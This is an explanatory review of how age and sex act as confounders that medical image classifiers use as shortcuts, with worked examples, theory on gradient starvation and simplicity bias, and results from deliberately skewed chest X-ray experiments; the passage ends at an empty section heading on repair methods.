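# Age and Sex as Confounders in Medical Classifiers, and Their Correction by Rebalancing

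## Background: age and sex as confounders of a diagnosis

A medical classifier is a program that takes a patient's X-ray, scan or record and estimates the probability that the patient has a certain disease. Developers train it on past cases, using an algorithm that adjusts a neural network until its probabilities fit the diagnoses that doctors recorded. But if the sick patients in the training data are mostly old and the healthy ones mostly young, a network that detects old age will get most of the diagnoses right, even if it can barely detect the disease.

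Age and sex are confounders when they are linked both to the diagnosis and to how the image or record looks, because a classifier can then use them in place of signs of the disease. Researchers have documented age, sex or race as unintended predictors in chest X-rays, mammography, retinal photographs and brain imaging, according to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025). Such predictors are shortcuts, meaning that they predict the diagnosis in the training data but not reliably in other patients. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists demographic imbalance as one source of shortcuts, alongside scanner artefacts and hospital workflows. A common correction is rebalancing, in which developers change the mix of training cases, or the weight of each case, until age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis.

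### From image to embedding to diagnosis

An image classifier usually has two parts, commonly called an encoder and a head. *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications* (Zhao, Adeli and Pohl, 2020) calls them a feature extractor and a predictor. The encoder reduces the image to a list of numbers, called the embedding, and the head turns the embedding into a diagnosis. In the simplest case, the head multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products and maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. No one specifies which features the encoder should compute. Training adjusts both parts together, and whatever helps the head predict the diagnosis ends up in the embedding.

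Whether a feature helps the network depends on the loss, the number that training minimizes. For yes-or-no diagnoses this is nearly always cross-entropy. If the network gives a patient probability p of being sick, the loss is −log p when the patient is sick and −log(1 − p) when the patient is healthy. For a sick patient, raising p from 0.6 to 0.8 reduces the loss from 0.51 to 0.22. The loss depends only on the probability and the recorded diagnosis, so a hardened artery that merely indicates age can reduce it as much as the edge of a tumour can.

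Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* that each case pushes the network by an amount equal to its error, |p − y|, where p is the predicted probability of disease and y is 1 for sick and 0 for healthy. They trained chest X-ray classifiers for a single pass through the data and averaged this error by age. The average error fell with age among sick patients and rose with age among healthy ones, almost in a straight line, with correlations above 0.9 in absolute value. A network that raises its probability of disease with age would produce this pattern. Kurian and colleagues take it as a sign of over-reliance on age, which is plausible, but the pattern alone isn't enough to show it. Disease may be further advanced in older patients and so easier to see, and a healthy old chest can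 look more like a sick one.

### Two routes between image and disease

Disease leaves visible signs in an image, such as fluid around a lung, and radiologists rely on these signs to make a diagnosis. Age changes the image whether or not the patient is ill, and it also changes the risk of illness. Image and diagnosis would therefore be correlated even if every sign of the disease were erased.

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, formalize this by splitting the image into features that the disease causes and features that reveal an attribute such as age. They call data unbiased when the attribute features add nothing to the prediction of the diagnosis once the disease features are known. When that condition fails, even a perfect learner with unlimited data would use age, because age improves the prediction on those data. This kind of confounding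 comes from the data rather than from a weak network or sloppy training, so a better network won't remove it.

A neural network can estimate a person's age and sex from a chest X-ray. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Using Deep Neural Networks for Predicting Age and Sex*, studied 66,643 X-rays of healthy adults from one hospital's screening programme, after removing images with lung disease, injuries or implants. Their network estimated age to within 2.1 years on average and classified sex with an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC, the standard score for classifiers, is the chance that the classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, or in this case a random member of one sex above a random member of the other. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Heat maps of the age network highlighted the spine, the first ribs, the aortic arch and the heart. Bones also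 lose density with age.

The brain changes steadily with age. In people with normal cognition, the whole brain shrinks by about 0.4% a year while the ventricles, its fluid-filled chambers, grow by 1.8% a year, according to *Characterization of Brain Volume Changes in Aging Individuals With Normal Cognition*. *Stable individual differences dominate adult brain volume variation until later life* also reports that grey matter declines almost linearly through adult life and that the ventricles enlarge faster after 50.

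Ageing can change the measurement that doctors use to detect a disease. Radiologists commonly suspect an enlarged heart when its width exceeds half the width of the chest. *Gender and Age Differences in Cardiac Size Parameters of Ghanaian Adults* (Brakohiapa, Botwe and Sarkodie, 2021) reports that ratio for 2,004 adults without known chest disease. The average rose from 45.9% among women in their twenties to 49.9% among women in their sixties, while for men it rose from 45.9% to 47.0%. If the values spread evenly around the average, close to half of those healthy women in their sixties would exceed the cut-off. Separating disease features from age features is therefore an idealisation, since the relative width of the heart can reflect both.

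Not every image type gives away both attributes equally well. Jones and Glocker report the AUROC of classifiers that colleagues and they trained directly to tell the groups apart:

| Image type | Dataset | Age (under 60, or 60 and over) | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | MIMIC | 0.930 | 0.986 |
| Chest X-ray | CheXpert | 0.920 | 0.980 |
| Skin photograph | HAM10000 | 0.803 | 0.723 |
| Retinal photograph | PAPILA | 0.812 | 0.642 |

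A network can use sex as a shortcut only if it can detect sex from the image, so this shortcut is more likely in chest X-rays than in this set of retinal photographs. The low figures apply to particular classifiers and datasets, and more images might raise them.

### Where the link between age and diagnosis comes from

Part of the link between age and diagnosis is biological. According to the Alzheimer's Association's *facts and figures*, 74% of the 7.4 million Americans aged 65 and older living with Alzheimer's dementia in 2026 are 75 or older. Any representative sample of patients will show that association, so a brain-scan classifier that assigns a higher risk to older brains reflects a real difference in risk.

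Another part comes from who gets a scan. The healthy people in the Ghanaian study needed X-rays for a visa, a job, a university place or a routine check-up, and their average age was 39, the same as in the screening programme of Yang, Pan and colleagues. Hospital patients are often older. In MIMIC, a collection from Boston, 55% of the X-rays belong to people aged 60 or older, according to Yang, Zhang and colleagues in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). A developer who took healthy cases from a screening clinic and sick ones from a hospital ward would introduce an age gap of perhaps two decades that has little to do with the disease. Referral can also change what the disease looks like. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of chest X-rays in which the same condition appears more severe in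 one sex because doctors diagnose that sex later.

The worst confounding comes from how researchers assemble the dataset. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams needed X-rays of patients without the virus and took them from a public pneumonia collection. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, found that 16 of the 61 papers in their review used this collection, often without mentioning that it consists of children aged one to five. If the COVID-19 patients are adults, they wrote, such a model "is merely detecting children vs. adults".

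*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* describes a case of confounding by age and how the team corrected it. The team had trained a classifier to focus on marked parts of the body, and it distinguished normal lungs, ordinary viral pneumonia and COVID-19 with 94.5% accuracy. Physicians on the team then noticed that the heat maps highlighted areas around the shoulders. These were growth plates, which close as the skeleton matures. Every image in the "normal" and "viral pneumonia" classes showed a child, while the COVID-19 patients were mainly older adults. The problem did not show up in the accuracy figure because the test images came from the same collection as the training images.

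### Association skew and representation skew

All these examples involve association skew, in which an attribute is linked to the diagnosis in the dataset, as when sick patients are older than healthy ones. Representation skew is a separate problem, in which one group is rarer than another, whatever its share of sick patients. If one patient in twenty is a child, and a fifth of the children and a fifth of the adults are ill, age is unrelated to the diagnosis and offers no shortcut. The network may still do badly on children because it was trained on so few of them. If instead half the patients are old and half young, and most of the old but few of the young are ill, age is an excellent shortcut even though neither group is rare.

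Representation skew is common in real collections. People over 80 make up 0.9% of the NIH chest X-ray collection from Maryland and 22.6% of PadChest from Spain, according to Yang, Zhang and colleagues. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* puts children at about 3% or less of the main public collections and warns that systems trained on adults may generalise poorly to them. Its figure for the NIH collection, under 1%, conflicts with the 4.8% that Yang, Zhang and colleagues give for ages up to 18, but children are scarce by either figure. Collecting more children, sick and healthy in the usual proportion, would ease that shortage but would not remove a link between age and diagnosis among the adults.

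### A confounder for which patients?

*Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* (Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda, 2017) counts a variable as a confound only if it affects the image and its association with the target in the sample differs from that in the "population-of-interest", the people on whom the model will be used. The paper gives the example of a clinical score that differs between men and women in the training sample. If the score differs in the same way among future patients, the sample is unbiased and sex is not a confound, even if it strongly affects the scans. The sample is biased if male and female patients will instead have similar scores.

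The same dataset can therefore be sound for one use and misleading for another. Suppose an Alzheimer's classifier has learned to weigh age heavily. This helps in a survey of everyone from 50 to 90, where age partly predicts who has the disease. But in a memory clinic where nearly all the patients are around 80, age doesn't distinguish the sick from the healthy, and the classifier will tend to flag both as having Alzheimer's.

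It is impossible to tell from the training data which situation applies. Jones and Glocker argue that one can construct opposing causal accounts that fit any given dataset equally well, and that every method for removing or measuring bias depends on accepting one of them. Somebody who knows the clinic has to decide which links to keep.

It is often hard to decide whether a model should use age and sex, because they can be both legitimate risk factors and shortcuts. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, give the example of breast cancer, which is far more common in women. A model without access to sex may lose accuracy, but one that relies on sex too heavily will miss tumours in men. Kurian and colleagues similarly object to forcing a network to ignore age altogether, because age also encodes clinically meaningful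 variation. If the model already uses age, a doctor who then adjusts its score for the patient's age may be counting age twice.

Definitions of a shortcut differ on whether a causal link can count as one. *ShortKit-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts, limits the term to non-causal correlations that become unstable when the patient population changes. Brown and colleagues also include causal links if using them makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. Their definition seems more workable for age, because hardly anyone can say how much of a given association is causal. However, it leaves the user to decide how much improvement is considerable.

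### Measuring the damage

AUROC doesn't measure what information a model uses, so a model can score well by inferring patients' ages. Error rates for each group are more informative. Calculating them requires a threshold, the probability above which the classifier reports disease. At a given threshold, the true-positive rate is the share of sick patients the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of healthy patients it flags. If it flags eight of a hundred healthy people, the false-positive rate is 8%.

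Zhao and colleagues trained a network to recognise HIV infection from brain scans, using patients with an average age of 51 and healthy people with an average age of 45. On a subset in which both groups had the same ages, an ordinary network had a true-positive rate of 65.7% among the older subjects and 36.3% among the younger, a difference that a single overall rate would not show.

The fairness gap is the difference between groups in the rate of missed cases or of false alarms. Here the network missed 34.3% of the older patients and 63.7% of the younger, a gap of 29.4 percentage points. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found gaps of up to 30% in chest X-ray models between people aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Newer and larger models also have gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examined a vision-language model in which 45 of 48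 X-ray findings had an age gap above 20%. A disease can look different, or be harder to see, at different ages, so a gap doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut.

Separation measures how much a classifier's true-positive and false-positive rates change with age, using patients of all ages instead of comparing only two age groups. Brown and colleagues calculate it by fitting one logistic curve to the true-positive rate as a function of age and another to the false-positive rate, then averaging the absolute values of the two age coefficients. A separation of zero means that neither rate steadily rises or falls with age. A separation of s corresponds to a change in the odds of e^(10s) − 1 over ten years, so 0.01 corresponds to 10.5% per decade and 0.02 to 22.1%.

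Brown and colleagues describe those percentages as changes in performance, but a logistic coefficient measures change in the odds. With a coefficient of 0.02, the odds rise by about 22% over ten years, which raises a true-positive rate of 80% to only about 83%. For rare events such as false alarms, the odds and the rate change by nearly the same percentage, and the same coefficient raises a false-positive rate of 5% to about 6%. Separation also captures only steady trends with age, so a model that fails mainly in middle age could score close to zero.

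## Theory: how an easily read variable crowds out signs of disease

A network may rely on age because age predicts the label better than signs of disease do in the training data, or because the network learns to use age sooner. These two causes are easy to confuse but call for different remedies. An example small enough to solve by hand separates them.

### A thousand patients

Suppose the training set holds 400 older sick patients, 100 older healthy ones, 100 younger sick ones and 400 younger healthy ones. Each combination of age and diagnosis is a cell. In both age groups, a lesion sign, such as a faint shadow on the X-ray, appears in 75% of sick patients and 25% of healthy ones.

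Half of the patients are sick, so the odds of disease start at 1 to 1. Since 80% of the sick but only 20% of the healthy are older, learning that a patient is older multiplies the odds by 4, and learning that the patient is younger divides them by 4. In the same way, finding the sign multiplies the odds by 3, and its absence divides them by 3.

| Patients | Sick | Healthy | Odds of disease | Probability of disease |
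|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, sign visible | 300 | 25 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| Older, no sign | 100 | 75 | 4 to 3 | 57% |
| Younger, sign visible | 75 | 100 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Younger, no sign | 25 | 300 | 1 to 12 | 8% |

Because 4 is larger than 3, the sign never moves a patient across the 50% threshold, so the best possible classifier at that threshold calls every older patient sick and every younger patient healthy. It is right for 80% of patients, but it misses all 100 younger cases and raises a false alarm for all 100 healthy older people while finding all 400 older cases. A classifier that used only the sign would be right for 75% of patients in each age group, but a developer who compared the two on accuracy would discard it.

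AUROC computed over all patients also hides the problem. The best classifier's probabilities do depend on the sign, and they give an AUROC of 0.88 over all patients but only 0.75 within either age group. The difference comes from pairs such as an older sick patient and a younger healthy one, which age alone ranks correctly.

The sign reveals the disease imperfectly, so age adds information here, and even Jones and Glocker's perfect learner would use age. If a sign were present in 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, finding it would multiply the odds of disease by 9 and outweigh age. Age therefore dominates the prediction most easily when the disease is hard to see.

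### The pull on the lesion weight

The example so far concerns the best possible classifier. How a network reaches it depends on the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight.

Let a be +1 for an older patient and −1 for a younger one, and let s be +1 if the sign is visible and −1 if it isn't. A head with one weight for each computes z = w_a·a + w_s·s and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The cross-entropy loss of one case changes with w_s at the rate (p − y)·s, where y is 1 for sick and 0 for healthy. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, moves each weight against the slope of the loss, so w_s changes in proportion to the average of (y − p)·s over all patients, which is the pull on the lesion weight. Each case contributes its error |p − y|, which Kurian and colleagues tracked by age, counted as positive if the sign's presence or absence matches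 the diagnosis and negative if it doesn't.

At the start, both weights are zero, so every p is 0.5 and every error is 0.5. The sign agrees with the diagnosis in 75% of patients, so its pull is 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.25. Age agrees in 80%, so its pull is 0.30, only slightly stronger.

Now suppose the network has fitted age and not yet the sign. Let q be the share of patients whose age agrees with their diagnosis. The network gives older patients a probability of q and younger ones 1 − q. Its error is then 1 − q for the patients whose age agrees, who make up a share q, and q for the exceptions, who make up 1 − q. The average error is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). Among typical patients and exceptions alike, the sign agrees with the diagnosis three times out of four, so half of this average survives after the minuses cancel some of the pluses:

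pull on the lesion weight = (0.75 − 0.25) × 2q(1 − q) = q(1 − q)

If age is unrelated to the diagnosis, q is 0.5 and the pull stays at 0.25. At q = 0.8 the pull drops to 0.16, and at q = 0.99 it drops to 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth of its starting value. The sign is as informative as before, but age already accounts for most of the cases from which the network could have learned it.

Although exceptions are fewer than typical patients, the two groups contribute equally to the average error, q(1 − q) each. In the example, 200 exceptions therefore contribute as much to the remaining pull as 800 typical patients. At q = 0.99, ten exceptions would contribute as much as 990 typical patients.

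The strength of a cue in the image also matters. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a linear model in which the true cue has strength β_c and always matches the label, while the shortcut has strength β_s and matches it with probability α. The shortcut dominates if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c. By that rule, an age cue three times as strong as the lesion cue would dominate if age matched the diagnosis in more than two thirds of patients, even if the lesion cue always matched it.

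The linear model still learns the sign if it is trained to convergence. The weights settle at ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for age and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for the sign. The sign's weight is the same whatever q is, so a high q only delays learning. But the example is limited because the sign is a ready-made input, while a real encoder has to build it from pixels. The gradient that reaches the encoder is the case's error multiplied by the head's weight on the feature, and that weight is close to zero for a feature that hardly exists yet. If training stops before the feature develops, or if the errors vanish for some other reason, a deep encoder may never form it.

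### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term gradient starvation for this effect, after observing that the most frequent features in a class slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) defined it formally in *Gradient Starvation*, where one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens under cross-entropy when two features differ in strength and their learning is coupled, meaning that the same training cases carry both. The proof covers two slightly coupled features and treats the network as linear in its weights, which is accurate only for extremely wide networks.

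The simplest demonstration used points in a plane and a network with 500 hidden units. When the two classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a small shift opened a narrow gap between the classes, the network separated them using only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, the usual penalties on large weights and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

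They also report a test on coloured handwritten digits, but it is weaker evidence for starvation than it seems. The network had to tell low digits from high ones, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the subset, and in only 10% of the test images. An ordinary network got 23.7% of the test images right, against 73.0% for one trained without colour. As with the thousand patients, the best possible classifier for the training data would also follow colour every time, because colour multiplies the odds by at least 4 and the digit by only 3. That classifier would score about 10% on the test, so a low score can occur without starvation.

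An experiment with sex as the shortcut is more telling, because the feature to be learned, hair colour, is usually easy to see in a photograph. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to distinguish blond from dark hair in pictures of celebrities, where blond men made up 0.85% of the training set. It classified 94.6% of test images correctly on average but only 40.4% in its worst group. They then replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming so confident that its errors vanish. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 83.2%, while the average fell to 91.6%. The gain is probably overstated, because the team tuned four settings for this task, but it shows that the network could evidently learn hair colour in men, which it had not done with the usual penalty.

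### Simplicity bias

Starvation explains why a network learns the second feature poorly, but not which feature it learns first. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it fully. They built datasets in which simple and complex features each predicted the label perfectly. One dataset joined a handwritten 0 to a picture of a car and a handwritten 1 to a picture of a truck. Four standard image networks trained on it relied entirely on the digit. Swapping the vehicles at random had no effect on their predictions, although one of these architectures distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

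In a harsher variant, the simple feature predicted only 95% of the labels and each complex feature predicted all of them. The networks still used the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on new data. When that feature was removed, they reached 100%. Since the complex features were the better predictors, the networks' reliance on the simple one came from the training.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found the same reliance on the easier feature in less extreme settings. They gave a small network one easy feature, which a linear rule could extract, and one hard feature, which required combining several inputs. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard one matched it 90% of the time. In their image experiments, which used colour, shape and texture, the network relied more on whichever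 feature was easier to read from its embedding before training.

A model can rely on a shortcut even when the shortcut is no simpler than the reliable feature. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) studies data in which the shortcut and a perfectly reliable feature are both linear. The best predictor would ignore the shortcut, but gradient training on cross-entropy still produces a model that uses it. The paper attributes this to the tendency of such training to favor large margins, the distances between training cases and the decision boundary.

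Networks plausibly pick up age sooner than disease, because age shows in the bones, the aorta and the heart all at once, while a small nodule covers a few pixels. But none of these experiments used medical images, so whether age is the simple feature there still has to be tested. Hermann and Lampinen's result suggests an easy test, which is to compare how well age and the disease can be read from the embedding of an untrained network.

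### Delay or permanent loss

The work from 2020 left open whether a crowded-out feature is learned late or never. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, answer this for a two-layer network trained in the ordinary way. The true signal in their data depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is informative by itself. The shortcut is a single input that usually matches the label. They prove that the network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. If cases where the shortcut doesn't match the label are rare enough, accuracy tends to 0% on those cases and to 100% on the rest, even when there is enough data that the network would have learned the true signal without the shortcut.

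In their proof, both features grow at first, though the signal starts much smaller, until the network relies entirely on the shortcut for its predictions. After that, the shortcut continues to grow, but more slowly, while the shrinking errors on typical cases suppress the signal, much as fitting age weakened the pull on the lesion weight.

The outcome can differ when the share of exceptions is fixed. In simulations with enough exceptions, the shortcut grows stronger than its accuracy warrants and then shrinks back, and some neurons pick up the signal after about 500 steps. For a simplified network with one neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the signal's growth rate as 2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of exceptions, or 1 − q. The first factor, 2λ(1 − λ), is the average error from the lesion calculation. The logarithm reflects the larger output weight that comes with a strong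 shortcut, which also amplifies the signal's gradient. Lowering λ from 0.2 to 0.01 therefore slows the signal's growth about fivefold, compared with sixteenfold in the linear example.

This only partly corrects the most pessimistic reading of gradient starvation. The full proof covers the case where exceptions are vanishingly rare, while the evidence for recovery comes from simulations and the one-neuron model. In one run, the signal remained suppressed even with 10% exceptions, which is not an extreme skew for clinical data.

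Adding patients can also lead a classifier to learn the sign of disease. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, in which a complex feature adds to the description length but can offset this by making the labels more predictable. In the thousand-patient example, age alone lowers the average loss from 0.693 to 0.500, and adding the sign lowers it to 0.415, a further reduction of 0.085 per patient. At q = 0.99 the further reduction is only 0.0054, so offsetting the same added length would take about sixteen times as many patients. Kasetty and colleagues found that networks on a partly synthetic benchmark switched features in the order the theory predicts. They also identify cases in which more data does harm, because it makes complex but unreliable cues worth learning.

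The strength of the bias depends on the optimiser, the rule that converts gradients into weight changes. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared plain gradient descent with Adam, a widely used alternative, and found that Adam learned more of the complex true feature and less of the shortcut. Shah and colleagues had found extreme bias with every optimiser they used, so switching to Adam may not prevent it. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), an optimiser that learns features more evenly did worse than gradient descent when the shortcut was faint and better when it was strong. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, questions whether simplicity itself causes the bias, since networks may favour frequent patterns and simple patterns may happen to be frequent.

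### Why a larger network can make it worse

A larger network can rely more on an easily read variable such as age, even though it has more capacity to learn the lesion too. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of increasing width on the same hair-colour task, giving rare groups more weight in the loss. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst group. The widest ones fitted every training image and misclassified more than 60% of theirs, although their average error was lower. Without the extra weight, error on the worst group was high at every width.

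Their explanation is memorisation. A large network can fit any exception by memorising random details of that image, and training favours solutions that require little memorisation. In the thousand-patient example, a network that relies on age must memorise 200 exceptions, while one that relies on the sign must memorise the 250 patients whose sign misleads. At q = 0.99, the figures would be 10 and 250. Memorising the exceptions also removes their errors, which supplied half of the remaining pull towards the sign.

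Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear model with added noise inputs. When about one case in 2,000 is an exception, the large model misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group, while a small one trained with weights misclassifies less than a quarter. Once the linear model fits every case, the weights make no difference, but discarding patients does. Cutting each cell of the example to 100 patients would leave 200 exceptions to age but only 100 to the sign. When Sagawa and colleagues equalised the groups this way in the hair-colour task, using 3.4% of the images, a large network's error in the worst group was 15.1%.

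In simulations, larger models did worse only when exceptions were rare and the shortcut was less noisy than the true feature. When the groups were balanced, larger models did better.

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) reach a related result without reweighting. They study labels that depend only on the true feature, so the shortcut adds nothing once that feature is known. Given enough data, plain linear regression then does not rely on the shortcut. Adding a penalty on large weights creates some reliance, and the penalty that gives the lowest error on data like the training data falls in a range where a larger penalty would increase the reliance further. Very wide networks with random, fixed first layers behave as if they had such a penalty even when they have none. The finding that plain regression ignores the shortcut does not apply to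 the thousand patients, because their sign reveals the disease only imperfectly and age would help even an unpenalised model.

### Absent or outweighed

When a classifier follows age and misses disease in younger patients, people often say it "hasn't learned the disease". That can mean the encoder never formed the lesion feature, so the embedding is the same whether or not the lesion is there. It can also mean the feature is in the embedding but the classification head gives more weight to age. Both networks make the same mistakes, so they can't be distinguished by their error rates.

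Suppose the embedding in the example contains both age and the sign, and a developer refits only the head on equal numbers of patients from each cell. Age then no longer predicts disease, so its weight goes to zero, while the sign keeps its weight of ln 3. The classifier now finds 75% of the sick patients in both age groups, instead of all the older ones and none of the younger ones. If the embedding contains age but not the sign, the refitted head can do no better than chance, because no choice of weights can restore information that the encoder has discarded.

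In 2020, Hermann and Lampinen could not recover their hard feature from a network that wasn't using it, even with non-linear decoders, which suggested that the feature was absent. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used more realistic images, training networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds when 95% of the birds appeared on a matching background. They found that the networks had learned the bird features as well as the background, since accuracy in the worst group rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when they replaced the background with plain grey. For a network trained with every bird on a matching background, it rose from 38.4% to 94%.

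Those networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes many birds, so they may have already learned the features before the experiment. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated the test with networks trained from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the shortcut matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, a simple classifier fitted to the frozen embedding recovered the complex feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. When the shortcut always matched the label, this still worked for the easier images, but not for cars and trucks. The two sets of results are compatible, because Shah and colleagues tested only the 100% case and looked only at the predictions. A few examples that break the shortcut seem to be enough for a network to learn the complex feature, but not for its final layer to rely on it.

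This agrees with LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, in which separate groups of neurons carried the signal and the shortcut. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports the same division and finds that refitting the last layer works by shifting weight away from the shortcut's neurons. Some more elaborate corrections may also work mainly by reweighting the last layer. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that a training method that concentrates on the worst-performing group owes most of its advantage to better weighting there, not to better features.

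Medical classifiers may not be in the same favourable position. *Freeze then Train* (2022) shows that ordinary training learns the true features well only if they are much less noisy than the shortcut. Birds and digits meet this condition because they are nearly unmistakable. The lesion sign in the example does not, since it is wrong in 25% of patients and age in only 20%, and many real signs of disease probably don't either. The paper also describes an intermediate state in which the feature is present but weak. Refitting the head then has to amplify it, which lowers accuracy.

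A developer can find out which situation applies by refitting the head on balanced patients kept out of training and comparing the result with a whole network trained on balanced data. If the two perform alike, the feature was outweighed, and refitting the head is enough to fix the problem and takes little compute. If the refitted head does much worse, the encoder lacks the feature. The comparison is needed because a low score could also mean that the disease is barely visible in the images. A high score doesn't show that the encoder learned the feature during training, since Hermann and Lampinen could read colour perfectly from an untrained network.

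If the encoder has not learned a feature, the correction has to be made during its training, such as by balancing the data from the start or adding a penalty like that of Pezeshki and colleagues. Balancing can change what the encoder learns. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) could read an artificial confounder from the embedding with 99.6% accuracy after skewed training, but only at chance level after balanced training. Where balancing isn't possible, the options are less certain. Shah and colleagues found that combining several independently trained networks did not help, because each ignored the same complex features. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method that blocks the directions that dominate a network's weights, forcing it to learn others. The method worked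 in one difficult test, but according to the paper there is no known general solution to simplicity bias.

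## Experiments with deliberately skewed training data

Clinical data rarely allow a clean comparison between skewed and unskewed training. A hospital whose heart-failure patients are unusually old will also differ from other hospitals in its scanners, referrals and treatments. Some researchers therefore create the skew themselves, as Brown and colleagues did with biased and balanced training sets. These researchers train one network on patients chosen so that age or sex correlates with the diagnosis and another on patients chosen so that it doesn't, then test both on the same people. If the training sets are otherwise alike, any difference in performance comes from the skew.

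### Making sex or age coincide with the diagnosis

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, studied 1,296 patients who developed acute respiratory failure at one large hospital. At least two clinicians reviewed each patient's chart and X-rays to judge how likely heart failure and pneumonia were. The team also ran the experiment on MIMIC and CheXpert, using pneumonia as the diagnosis because neither dataset has a label for heart failure.

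The researchers first trained networks to predict sex and age from the images. The networks predicted sex almost perfectly in every dataset. For age, split at about 60, the AUROC was 0.90 in MIMIC and 0.95 in CheXpert, but only 0.72 in the hospital cohort, which had fewer than 1,000 patients for training.

The researchers then chose training patients so that the attribute fully predicted the diagnosis. In the version skewed by sex, every woman in the training set had heart failure and none of the men did. The comparison set had a similar size and a similar share of sick patients, but sex and diagnosis were not linked in it or in the test set.

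| Dataset and diagnosis | AUROC for reading sex | AUROC for the diagnosis, unskewed training | AUROC for the diagnosis, sex-skewed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital cohort, heart failure | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| MIMIC, pneumonia | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| CheXpert, pneumonia | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

In MIMIC, the skewed network did little better than guessing. Lack of data can't explain this, because the skewed network's training set was slightly larger than the unskewed network's.

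Age skew also lowered the AUROC in both public collections. In the hospital cohort, the drop could have been due to chance (p = 0.20). Networks detected age poorly there, which would fit with there being no real drop, but the test set of 111 patients could easily have been too small to show one. How well networks detect an attribute also doesn't perfectly predict how much harm a skew does. They detected pacemakers about as well as they detected sex, yet a complete skew by pacemaker did no measurable harm. Only 9% of the patients had a pacemaker, however, so the estimate of that skew's effect is very imprecise.

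When the skew is complete, every patient with heart failure in the training data is a woman and every patient without it is a man, so q is 1 in the notation of the thousand-patient example. No algorithm could tell from these labels alone whether it should learn the disease or the sex. The experiment therefore measures which of two equally accurate explanations a network learns, and when the alternative to the disease was sex, it mostly learned sex.

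### Reading sex from the diagnosis output

A low AUROC for heart failure could mean that the network learned to recognize sex instead, or that it learned nothing useful. To distinguish between these, Jabbour and colleagues calculated a second AUROC by scoring the network's predicted probabilities of heart failure against sex. This AUROC is the chance that a random woman receives a higher probability of heart failure than a random man. Sex and diagnosis are unrelated in the test set, so a network that relied only on signs of disease would score about 0.5.

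On a test set with equal numbers in each cell, the best classifier from the thousand-patient example would have an AUROC of 0.63 for disease, down from 0.88. Its AUROC for age would be 1.00, because it would still give every older patient a higher probability than every younger one. A classifier that used only the lesion sign would score 0.75 for disease and 0.5 for age.

The real networks behaved much like that classifier. After training on sex-skewed data, the heart-failure output had an AUROC of 0.92 for sex and 0.59 for heart failure. After training on age-skewed data, it had 0.81 for age and 0.66 for heart failure. (For the sex skew, the paper gives the heart-failure figure as 0.66 in one place and 0.59 in another. The 95% interval around the lower figure runs from 0.46 to 0.70, so the difference means little.)

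### A repair that keeps the skewed data

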